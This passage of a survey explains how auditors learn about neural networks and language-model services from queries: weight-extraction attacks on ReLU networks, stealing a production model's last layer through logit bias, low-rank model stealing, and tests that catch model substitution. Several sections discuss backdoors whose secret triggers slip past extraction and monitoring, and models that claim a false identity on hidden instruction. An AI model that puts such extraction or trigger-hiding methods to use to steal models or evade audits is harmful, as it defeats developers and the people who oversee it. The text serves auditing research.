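| Small test network, Carlini and colleagues | 3 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 2^−23 at worst |
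| Digits, Liu and colleagues | 8 | 6,700 | 300 million | under 0.003% on 75% of inputs |
| Photographs, Liu and colleagues | 8 | 25,000 | 930 million | under 0.04% on 74% of inputs |

The eight-layer networks have only eight neurons per layer, but copying one took about a hundred times as many queries as copying the much larger single-layer network. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered the weights of only 12 neurons, all imprecisely.

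For the photograph classifier, the attack recovered 99.9 percent of the weights that can affect the output. The roughly 25 missing weights are enough to make the copy unreliable on a quarter of the input space. The percentage makes the copy look more accurate than it is because about 98 percent of the network's weights are in the first layer. Current methods cannot recover some of the missing weights. If a neuron switches on or off only where an earlier neuron is inactive, measurements at those switching points carry no information about the weight between the two, so collecting more of them doesn't help. That weight can still affect the output where both neurons are active.

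In these experiments, each pixel of the input can take any value from −1,000 to 1,000. Real images fill almost none of this input space, so 74 percent coverage of it could mean nearly perfect or quite poor coverage of photographs.

### Labels, rounding and other obstacles

All these attacks need the network's raw output in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding the output to four decimals makes small changes in slope hard to detect, and taking larger steps to compensate risks crossing another neuron's boundary. Many classifiers return only a label, but an auditor can still look for the inputs at which the label changes. In a ReLU network, those inputs form a surface made of flat pieces. The surface can bend where a neuron switches on or off, so its shape carries information about the weights.

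*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini, Shamir and co-authors, claims an efficient attack of this kind. Liu and colleagues point out that in practice the attack reached the fourth layer in only one network, whose shape happened to avoid the problems they had identified. Ito, Miura and Todo challenge the claimed running time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Research on attacks that use only labels continues at a small scale. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the recovery of signs, in tests on images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) aims for a complete attack from labels alone, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims for one that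 doesn't need the number and width of the layers in advance.

These attacks are far from working on large language models, which have billions of weights, shortcuts between layers that the attacks exclude, and mostly smooth activation functions with no sharp switches to find. The models' logits do reveal some facts about the final layer. Outputs can also determine the weights of some smooth networks in principle. Canales-Martínez and colleagues recall a 1994 proof by the mathematician Charles Fefferman that this is true, up to trivial rearrangements of the weights, for networks built from the sigmoid function. The proof requires perfect knowledge of the output, which no finite set of queries provides.

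### Networks that resist queries

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no technique will extend these attacks to every ReLU network. How much an auditor can be sure of recovering depends on the network's depth and on whether its weights are typical or worst-case.

One hidden layer is always manageable. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an algorithm that produces an approximate copy of any such network in polynomial time. The copy has a small average error on Gaussian inputs, meaning inputs whose coordinates follow independent bell curves. It may still be wrong in places, and a network with three neurons shows why:

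F(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − w) − max(0, 2x − 2a − w).

This function is zero everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + w. The slopes at two points on either side of the bump are both zero, so they don't help the auditor locate it. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/w queries. As with a single hidden input, an algorithm can miss the bump and still have a low average error.

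Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, recover networks exactly, but not all networks. For one hidden layer they require "general position", which rules out coincidences such as two neurons switching at almost the same place. The number of queries is then roughly proportional to the number of weights. They avoid the search for signs by using the identity

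z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z).

A neuron with the wrong sign differs from the right one only by a linear function, so the algorithm adds one linear term to the copy and fits it at the end.

The result for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers, also requires that the first hidden layer be no wider than the input and that the network's output respond to every change in the first hidden layer's output. The second requirement holds for most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. This guarantee does not cover networks that narrow from layer to layer, as many classifiers do.

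General position is a mild condition in theory, because adding a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to every weight, where d is the number of inputs, almost always produces it. But the theorem assumes answers of unlimited precision, and 64-bit arithmetic keeps only 53 significant binary digits. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, a change that small would be lost to rounding when added to a weight of ordinary size.

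*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every network with two hidden layers from random Gaussian inputs and the network's exact outputs, assuming that "learning with rounding" is hard. Learning with rounding is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from rounded results of arithmetic with it, and several proposed encryption schemes rely on its difficulty. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, under a related assumption, even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from random examples when the outputs are slightly noisy.

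The second result concerns a learner who can query the network on any input. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, even someone who can choose the inputs. Small circuits can compute such functions, and ReLU networks can simulate those circuits. An efficient learner that could predict the network's answers on new inputs would therefore break the pseudorandom function. Under the standard decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, six hidden layers are enough for this argument to hold.

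A pseudorandom function reads bits, while a network accepts any numbers, and an auditor might hope to learn something from the inputs in between. Chen and colleagues prevent this by building a network that computes

max(0, P(bits of x) − B(x)),

where P is the pseudorandom function, the bits record which coordinates of x are positive, and B is a publicly known function that is large when a coordinate is too close to zero to round safely. Anyone who knows the value of P on the rounded bits can work out the network's answer at x. Querying between the bits therefore adds nothing, and neither does measuring slopes. The neurons that hold the key switch only where B has already forced the output to zero, so the changes of slope that Carlini and colleagues rely on never reach the output.

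Daniely and Granot's algorithm is consistent with the hardness theorem for two hidden layers, partly because the algorithm chooses its queries and the theorem is about random examples. Another hardness theorem does cover chosen queries, but it concerns deeper networks and shows only that some of them are hard to learn. The trained digit classifiers contain no secret keys, and nobody designed them to withstand chosen inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such inputs. A developer could deliberately build a network that can't be copied, for instance by embedding a keyed function in it.

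Queries are enough for every network with one hidden layer but, under standard assumptions, not for every network with six. The cases in between are still open. Chen and colleagues say that settling them seems tied to the old open problem of how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function.

### What an auditor gains from a copy

A copy of the network turns black-box access into something close to white-box access. The auditor can run the copy as often as their own computing time allows, without fees or query limits and without the developer seeing which inputs they try. Extracting the digit classifier took about as many queries as plain sampling needs to find one failure that occurs on one input in a million.

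The copy also gives the auditor gradients, which the better search and importance-sampling methods need. When a search on the copy finds a failure, the auditor can check with one query whether the original fails too, so false alarms caused by errors in the copy are easy to dismiss. Failures of the original that the copy lacks are a bigger problem, because nothing prompts the auditor to look for them.

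According to Jagielski and colleagues, a functionally equivalent copy lets someone check whether the network's internal numbers encode attributes unrelated to its task. For example, an auditor could check whether a hiring model represents an applicant's sex. How much anyone can learn from weights in practice is a separate computational question.

The auditor also needs to know how closely the copy matches the original. Proving that the two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, so in practice the auditor compares their outputs on random inputs. A long run without a disagreement puts a statistical limit on how often they differ on such inputs.

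Such a check could easily miss a backdoor, and so could the extraction. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their attack cannot detect a neuron that almost never switches between active and inactive, and they treat this omission as harmless because the copy remains a very close approximation. They found neurons that were always inactive in the networks they trained. A neuron that responds only to a secret trigger would look like one of these, and the copy would leave it out.

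## What a language model's output probabilities reveal about its structure

The attacks on ReLU networks don't extend to large language models, but an auditor who can see a language model's output probabilities can recover the size of its last layer and most of that layer's content. This is possible because the layer creates a simple algebraic pattern in the outputs. A looser pattern of the same kind, across whole passages of text, might let an auditor learn much more of the model's behaviour.

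### The rank of a table of logits

A language model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, where h is the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W that has one row per token, which gives one logit per token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In Meta's open LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a few thousand numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

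Suppose a model has h = 2 and only four tokens, A to D, and the rows of W are (1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (3, 1). A prompt with hidden vector (x, y) then gives the logits x + y, x − y, 2x and 3x + y. Three prompts might produce this table:

| Hidden vector (invisible to the auditor) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| (3, 4) | 7 | −1 | 6 | 13 |

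The third row of logits is the sum of the first two. Every later row will also be a combination of the first two, because any pair of numbers is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, which equals the hidden dimension, h. In general the rank can't exceed h, and it reaches h after enough varied prompts, unless the model leaves part of its hidden vector unused.

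In every row of logits, column C equals A + B and column D equals 2A + B. The auditor can therefore write down a last layer with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), which takes the logits of A and B as its hidden vector. Multiplying this layer by the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives W, the model's actual last layer. Both layers fit the logits equally well, so the logits determine the last layer only up to multiplication by an invertible h × h matrix, called a "change of basis".

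Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this algebra into a working attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Computers round their arithmetic, so in practice no row is an exact combination of the others. The attack computes the table's singular values, which measure how much the table varies along each independent direction. The values for real directions are much larger than those caused by rounding, so the attack finds the hidden dimension by counting the values before the sharpest drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough to make the drop visible.

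For five of six open models, the estimated number of dimensions was within one of the designed number. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which was designed with 768 dimensions but uses only 757, the number the method estimated. After the best change of basis, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 3 × 10^−5 and 6 × 10^−4, compared with 2 × 10^−2 for a randomly initialised matrix.

### Commercial models and their interfaces

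No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a number of their choice, a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. An auditor can use a large bias to push four tokens into the top five, alongside the token that was originally most likely. If a token with a bias of 20 now has a log-probability 9 higher than the original top token's, its logit was 11 lower before the bias. Repeating this for other groups of four gives every logit relative to that of the original top token.

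To find the hidden dimension h, the auditor needs somewhat more than h prompts and somewhat more than h tokens for each. If h is 2,048 and each query covers four tokens, this takes about a million queries. The attack on OpenAI's babbage model, which has this hidden dimension, took fewer than four million. The table gives the costs for the five OpenAI models in the study, all on sale on 1 January 2024.

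| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attack and confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two dimensions for GPT-3.5.

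For an auditor, the hidden dimension is mainly a clue to a model's total size, since wider models tend to have more weights. The last layer holds only a small share of those weights, about 262 million (0.4 percent) in the 65-billion-weight LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to the layer before it, because the computation there is no longer linear.

The change of basis remains unknown partly because it is hard to compute. Carlini and colleagues show that a transformer's outputs in principle determine about half of the h² missing numbers, but they have no efficient method for finding them. Developers also tend to store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and very few changes of basis would give every weight one of the few values this precision allows. This constraint could identify W almost exactly, but finding the right basis is NP-hard in general.

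After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities does not prevent the attack if users can still set a logit bias. An auditor can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best version of this method needs 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as when five log-probabilities are visible. Removing the logit bias stops all the attacks in the paper. A developer can also make the attack return the wrong dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look like a model with 1,024 dimensions by adding small random components to its last layer.

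*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) states that many interfaces return the next token's logits for any text the user submits, while some proprietary ones return only sampled tokens. The paper doesn't name the providers, so an auditor would have to check each interface.

### Tables of whole continuations

The last layer constrains only the next token, but auditors usually care about whole answers. To study whole answers, theorists use a table with one row for every possible history (the text so far) and one column for every possible future (the text that follows). In the simplest version, each entry is the probability Pr[f | h] that the model continues history h with future f. The table is too large to write down, but if its rank is a small number S, then S well-chosen rows determine the rest, because every other row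 is a linear combination of them.

Hidden Markov models, an early type of language model, have this property. Such a model is always in one of S hidden states. At each step it emits a token that depends on the state and then moves at random to another state. A history affects the future only by changing how likely each state is, so every row of the table is a weighted average of S basic rows.

A low rank doesn't make a model easy to learn from samples of its text. Suppose a model generates 100 random bits, then a final bit that indicates, with 90 percent accuracy, whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd. A hidden Markov model can do this while tracking little more than whether the count so far is odd or even. But finding the secret set from samples is the problem of learning a noisy parity, for which no efficient method is known.

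An auditor who can choose the history can easily find the set. They submit 100 bits, all 0 except for a single 1, and let the model write the last bit. If the model usually writes 1, the position of the submitted 1 belongs to the set. Repeating this 20 times for each of the 100 positions takes 2,000 queries.

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of access, which theorists call conditional queries. The learner submits any history and receives a random continuation, so it needs only text and the freedom to write the beginning of the model's output. Their first algorithm required the exact conditional probabilities. They extended it to sampled continuations, but the guarantee depended on a property of the table they called fidelity. Some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, and Kakade and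 colleagues had no evidence that those models were actually hard to learn. They left open whether an efficient algorithm could do without the condition.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an algorithm that uses conditional queries to copy any language model of rank S. For a model that writes texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of size O, the numbers of queries and computation steps are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability 1 − η, the copy's distribution over whole texts is within total variation distance η of the original's. An auditor can then sample from the copy without querying the original again.

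The algorithm stores a small set of histories for each position in the text, chosen so that every other history's row is approximately a combination of their rows, with coefficients of limited size. To write a text, the copy tracks the coefficients for the text so far, uses them to predict the next token, and converts them to the next position's set. Each conversion can multiply the errors, so over a long text they could grow exponentially. After each step, Liu and Moitra therefore replace the current estimate with the closest valid one, under a measure of distance that keeps old errors from growing.

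### Low rank in the logits

Real language models don't have low rank in this sense. Golowich and colleagues observe that for randomly drawn histories, the model's likely continuations of one have almost no overlap with those of another. For example, a passage about volcanoes and a passage about tax law lead to different texts. The rows for these histories then have almost nothing in common, so each new history adds one to the rank.

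A model's table of logits can have a much lower rank than its table of probabilities. Suppose a model reads 20 bits and copies them, with a small chance of error at each bit. There are 2^20 (about a million) possible histories, each with its own most likely continuation, and the table of probabilities has a rank of 2^20. But the logit for each copied bit depends on only one bit of the history. Twenty numbers, one for each bit, are enough to compute every logit in every row, so the table of logits has a rank of at most 20.

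The logit version of the table again has a row for every history h. Each column now combines a future f with a candidate z for the token after it, and the entry is

L(z | h, f) = log Pr[z | h, f] − the average of log Pr[z′ | h, f] over all tokens z′.

Subtracting the average removes a constant that does not affect the probabilities. A model has logit rank d if no table of this kind, however large, has rank above d. In that case, d numbers summarise any history well enough to compute the logits of everything that might follow it.

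The argument about the last layer limits the rank to h for the columns that belong to one future. Each additional future can contribute another h dimensions, so the argument doesn't guarantee a low logit rank. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models have one.

The same team's earlier paper, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), measured this structure in five open models with 1 to 7 billion weights: two sizes of OLMo and one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Mamba families. The team took up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from sources such as Wikipedia and looked at the 50 most likely next tokens after each future. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

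If α is above 1/2, then for any given relative accuracy some fixed rank is enough, however large the table grows, but if α is below 1/2, the rank required for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. Most of the trained models had an α slightly above 1/2, while an untrained OLMo-1b had an α of 0.374, so training creates the low-rank structure.

But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. At that value, the error of the best rank-r approximation to a very large table shrinks like r^(−0.036), so halving the error requires a rank about 200 million times larger. These models are "approximately low rank" only if the approximation can be fairly rough.

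A rough approximation of a prompt's row can be enough to generate a continuation of that prompt. Golowich and colleagues approximated a target prompt's row by a linear combination of the rows of other histories. They then generated a continuation of the target by querying OLMo-1b only on those other histories and combining the logits with the same coefficients. The predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were, even when the other histories were random sequences of tokens.

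An auditor might use this to find out how a model would respond to a prompt that an input filter blocks. The experiment doesn't demonstrate this use, because its coefficients came from queries that contained the target prompt. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different, weaker model could supply the coefficients, but haven't tested this.

### Learning a model from its logits

The earlier of the two 2025 papers also proves that an algorithm with access to exact logits can learn any model whose logit rank is exactly d. The algorithm produces a copy whose expected total variation distance from the original is at most ε, and its query count and running time are polynomial in d, the vocabulary size, the text length T and 1/ε. The December paper extends this result to models whose logits are only close to a low-rank table. Closeness is measured on average over the table's entries, where the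 history and the future come from separate texts that the model generated, except for a random token at the end of each.

The algorithm builds a provisional copy of the model from a short list of futures and checks the copy's predictions against the real logits on freshly sampled text. Whenever a prediction fails, the algorithm adds the future that exposed the failure to the list and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the list had missed, and because the space has d dimensions, this can happen only about d times at each position, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm builds its list this way because it can't simply sample futures in advance and compare rows on those, as the methods for low-rank probabilities do. To prevent errors from growing along the text, it solves for the coefficients at all positions at once, with a cap on their size.

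Golowich and colleagues call this the first complete learning guarantee for a class of distributions that plausibly includes modern language models. It doesn't contradict the theorem that some networks can't be learned efficiently from queries. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model whose last token is a pseudorandom function of the preceding text must have a high logit rank, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

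However, the guarantee doesn't yet apply to the models that Golowich and colleagues measured. It requires the average error of the rank-d approximation to be below about d^(−9.5), and further factors for text length and vocabulary make the requirement stricter. In OLMo2-1b, they found that the error falls like d^(−0.1). At rank 500, the error would have to be below about 2 × 10^(−26), but the measured trend implies that it is still about half its value at rank 1.

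The bound on the number of queries grows with the thirteenth power of the text length, and for texts of 100 tokens that factor alone is 10^26. Such bounds often overstate the number of queries needed in practice. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories, produced a copy of rank 4,000 whose output was at least readable, such as a passage in which a baby bear "was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

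### Rare inputs and text-only access

Even if the assumptions held and an auditor obtained a copy within a total variation distance of 1 percent, the copy could disagree completely with the original on any group of texts that makes up 1 percent of what the original writes. The distance is measured over texts the model generates from scratch, not over the prompts users send. If a trigger phrase appears in one in a trillion of the model's own texts, the guarantee covers the behaviour after it only when the distance ε is below 10^(−12). The number of queries grows as 1/ε⁴, so this level of accuracy contributes a factor of 10^48.

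The algorithm is unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by chance because of how it chooses its queries. Each query consists of the beginning of one text sampled from the model, one arbitrary token, and a stretch of another sampled text. Golowich and colleagues chose this design because a real model's logits are close to low rank on typical text, but need not be on sequences the model would almost never write, which Liu and Moitra's algorithm can query. This makes the theorem relevant to real models, but a backdoor triggered by a dozen random tokens would almost certainly not affect any of the answers the algorithm receives.

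Liu and Moitra showed that sampled text is enough when a model's probabilities have low rank. Nobody knows whether it is enough when the logits have low rank. The obstacle is that very unlikely tokens matter once an algorithm combines logits. Suppose that two tokens have logits of 40 and 0 after one history, and 40 and 20 after another. The second token appears at most about twice in a billion samples in either case, so an auditor who sees only text can't tell the histories apart. If the algorithm then divides the logits by 40, they become 1 and 0 in the first case and 1 and 0.5 in the second. The auditor can't tell whether the second token's probability is now 27 percent or 38 percent.

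An auditor can estimate logits from samples if no token is too unlikely. When all centred logits lie between −λ and λ, the number of samples needed per history grows in proportion to e^(2λ) times the vocabulary size. With λ = 10 and 100,000 tokens, that product is about 5 × 10^13. Some interfaces let users raise the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the model draws a token. If the auditor can raise it enough to bring λ down to 1, text-only access is in theory nearly as good as access to logits and requires only polynomially more work. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers the cases in between with a noisy logit oracle, which includes exact logits and sampled tokens as special cases.

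Golowich and colleagues leave the question open for the case where the temperature cannot be controlled, but they give a reason to expect difficulty. An efficient and sufficiently accurate text-only algorithm would also give an efficient way to learn, from queries, any yes-or-no function that depends on whether a weighted sum of a few parities exceeds a threshold. They know of no efficient method for learning such functions.

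## Identifying the model and its training data from outputs

An auditor can often answer a narrow question about a model without rebuilding it. A customer may only want to know whether a service runs the model it advertises, and an author may only want to know whether a certain book was in the training data. Ordinary text outputs are often enough to answer the customer's question, but they reveal much less about whether the book was used in training.

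### Comparing a service with a reference model

A company that sells access to an open model can save money by quantizing it, which means storing the weights in fewer bits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to detect changes like this. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

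In their main experiments, both sides continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per extract and up to 50 tokens per answer. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they contain the same token. The distance between the two sides is

(average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one reference and one service answer).

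Suppose the reference model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the service always answers "yes". Two reference answers agree half the time, two service answers always agree, and a reference answer agrees with a service answer half the time. The distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the service also split its answers evenly, the distance would be 0.

The distance measured from a small sample is rarely exactly 0, even when the models are identical. The auditor therefore pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the original distance. An auditor who flags services with a p-value below 5 percent will wrongly flag an honest service about 5 percent of the time.

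With ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions of five models with a median probability of 77.4 percent. It was much weaker when the service only switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and it failed on some models despite the high median. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to 8-bit versions of smaller models and detected them less than 20 percent of the time, usually no more often than the test's false-alarm rate.

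In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a model offered by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. They flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from those weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded that company.

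Two different models can have a distance of zero, even when it is measured with unlimited samples. Suppose one model writes AA or BB and another writes AB or BA, each with equal probability. Any two answers agree in one position on average, whichever models they come from, so the distance is 0 even though the two models never write the same answer. Gao and colleagues considered measures without this weakness, but those need far more samples.

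### Partial substitution

A provider can also mix models. If a service sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, about 180 of 200 answers still come from the advertised one. Such a mixture is harder to detect because honest providers also differ in their temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, which they mostly don't document. A test that accepts only one setting will flag honest services that use others, but broadening it to accept every honest setting may make it miss the mixture.

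*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the service per prompt. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them by how unlikely its tokens are. If the service runs the same model, the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test assumes that the auditor knows the service's settings.

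*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, drops that assumption. It also scores each answer with a local copy of the advertised model. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, and an answer's score is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

Honest settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together. The auditor removes this shift by choosing the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. A substitute model produces individual answers that remain improbable at any temperature, so the auditor counts the answers with a score z above 3. The service fails the audit if this count exceeds what the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest settings.

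With 200 requests, which cost under $0.16, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 commercial endpoints that the company had classed as honest. The table shows how often the method detected a 10 percent substitution for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 100% | 100% |
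| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests left the 0 percent in the last row unchanged. Whether an auditor can detect a substitute therefore depends on how the provider runs it as well as on its weights. On short answers, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues never detected the main substitute at a 10 percent substitution rate, for either of two advertised models. These comparisons come from the company that designed the competing method.

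### Watching a service for changes

An auditor can check whether a model has changed by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones, without a trusted copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token of output with its log-probabilities. The log-probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the auditor averages several responses from each period and applies the same shuffling test to the difference between the averages.

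They tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. A changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for model equality testing and 50 percent by chance. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

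Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which the providers confirmed. Their method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, detects changes from text output alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Suppose the two start exactly tied and an update raises one token's logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share of their combined probability rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995 percent, so the other token almost never appears.

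The auditor finds such prompts by trying short random inputs three times each and keeping those that give different answers. This worked on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. If two tokens are exactly tied, three new samples will all show the same token a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. One prompt with three samples would therefore produce many false alarms, so the researchers combine five prompts. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public log, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

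Even if monitoring finds no change, the service may have run the wrong model from the first day. Monitoring might detect a backdoor added by fine-tuning, since Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on computer code changed even its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Monitoring would miss a separate program that intercepts only requests containing a secret phrase.

### Architecture and lineage

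Without a reference model, an auditor can still try to infer how a model was built. In the early study *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) trained 10,000 small classifiers of handwritten digits that differed in attributes such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the portion of the data used. They sent the same 100 images to 5,000 models from the resulting collection and trained a separate network to predict 12 attributes from the outputs. On 1,000 other models from the collection, the network's average accuracy was 73.4 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was still 69.7 percent when it was given only each model's ranking of the ten digits.

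Accuracy varied widely between attributes. The second network identified which portion of the training data a model had been trained on 90 percent of the time, where guessing would give 14 percent, but it could barely tell whether a model was several models combined. Training the collection of models took 40 days of computation on a graphics processor. Nobody can afford to train thousands of large language models for this purpose, but an auditor who sees a model's logits can compute its hidden dimension directly.

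Asking a language model to identify itself works poorly. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned usually named their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5 percent of the time. They generally claimed another identity when given a hidden instruction to do so.

Fingerprinting compares a model's answers to selected questions with a database of answers from known models and returns the closest match. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one such tool, LLMmap, on services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised.

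To measure the error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up three endpoints that served the model they claimed to serve and three that served known substitutes. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the genuine models 3 percent of the time and missed the substitutes 5 percent of the time. Model equality testing wrongly flagged the genuine models 4.67 percent of the time and missed the substitutes 18.67 percent of the time. With a false positive rate of 3 percent, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches would be expected to be a false positive, if rates from such a small trial carry over to the real services.

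A mismatch doesn't reliably identify the substitute, because the tool always returns a model from its database. The "GPT-5" from each of two services was closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own entry. The real substitute may have been missing from the database.

One reseller's Gemini-2.5-flash passed several tests but scored only about 37 percent on medical exam questions, compared with 84 percent for the official service. Its fingerprint matched at almost the same distance as the official version's. The equality test found no difference on mathematics and science questions, but it did find differences on harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the differences.

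Lineage is the question of whether someone made a model by further training another. Equality tests are too sensitive to answer it, since Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps. Fingerprints are designed to survive further training. According to Zhu and colleagues, developers can plant one before release by fine-tuning the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt. If a suspected descendant gives the same response, that is hard to explain by coincidence, but a real descendant may have lost the response in later training.

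If the developer planted no identifying signal, the auditor has to judge whether the two models are more alike than unrelated models would be. Gao and colleagues measured distances between 13 models and found that those in the same family were usually closer than those of the same size. They attribute this to training data. Two models that share no weights can therefore resemble each other because they were trained on similar text, or because one was trained on the other's answers. Enough retraining can also hide the fact that one model was derived from another.

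### Membership inference

Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, so in the simplest test the auditor computes the record's probability under the model and concludes that it was in the training data if that probability is above some threshold.

An auditor can test whether a document was in the training data by checking whether the model has a low loss on it, where loss is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text. This can work for a small model that sees each example many times. A large language model typically sees most documents once or a few times among billions of others, so training on a document lowers its loss only slightly. Documents also differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose the average loss per token ranges from 2 to 4 across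 documents, and having seen a document once lowers its loss by 0.01. A routine legal notice that the model has never seen will then have a lower loss than a poem it was trained on. The auditor could correct for this by comparing the model with one trained without the document, but that means training another large model.

Whether a text was in the training data can be ambiguous. A developer may never have collected a news article but may have trained the model on other pages that quote most of it. The model will then assign the article a high probability, and an auditor will classify it as a member of the training data.

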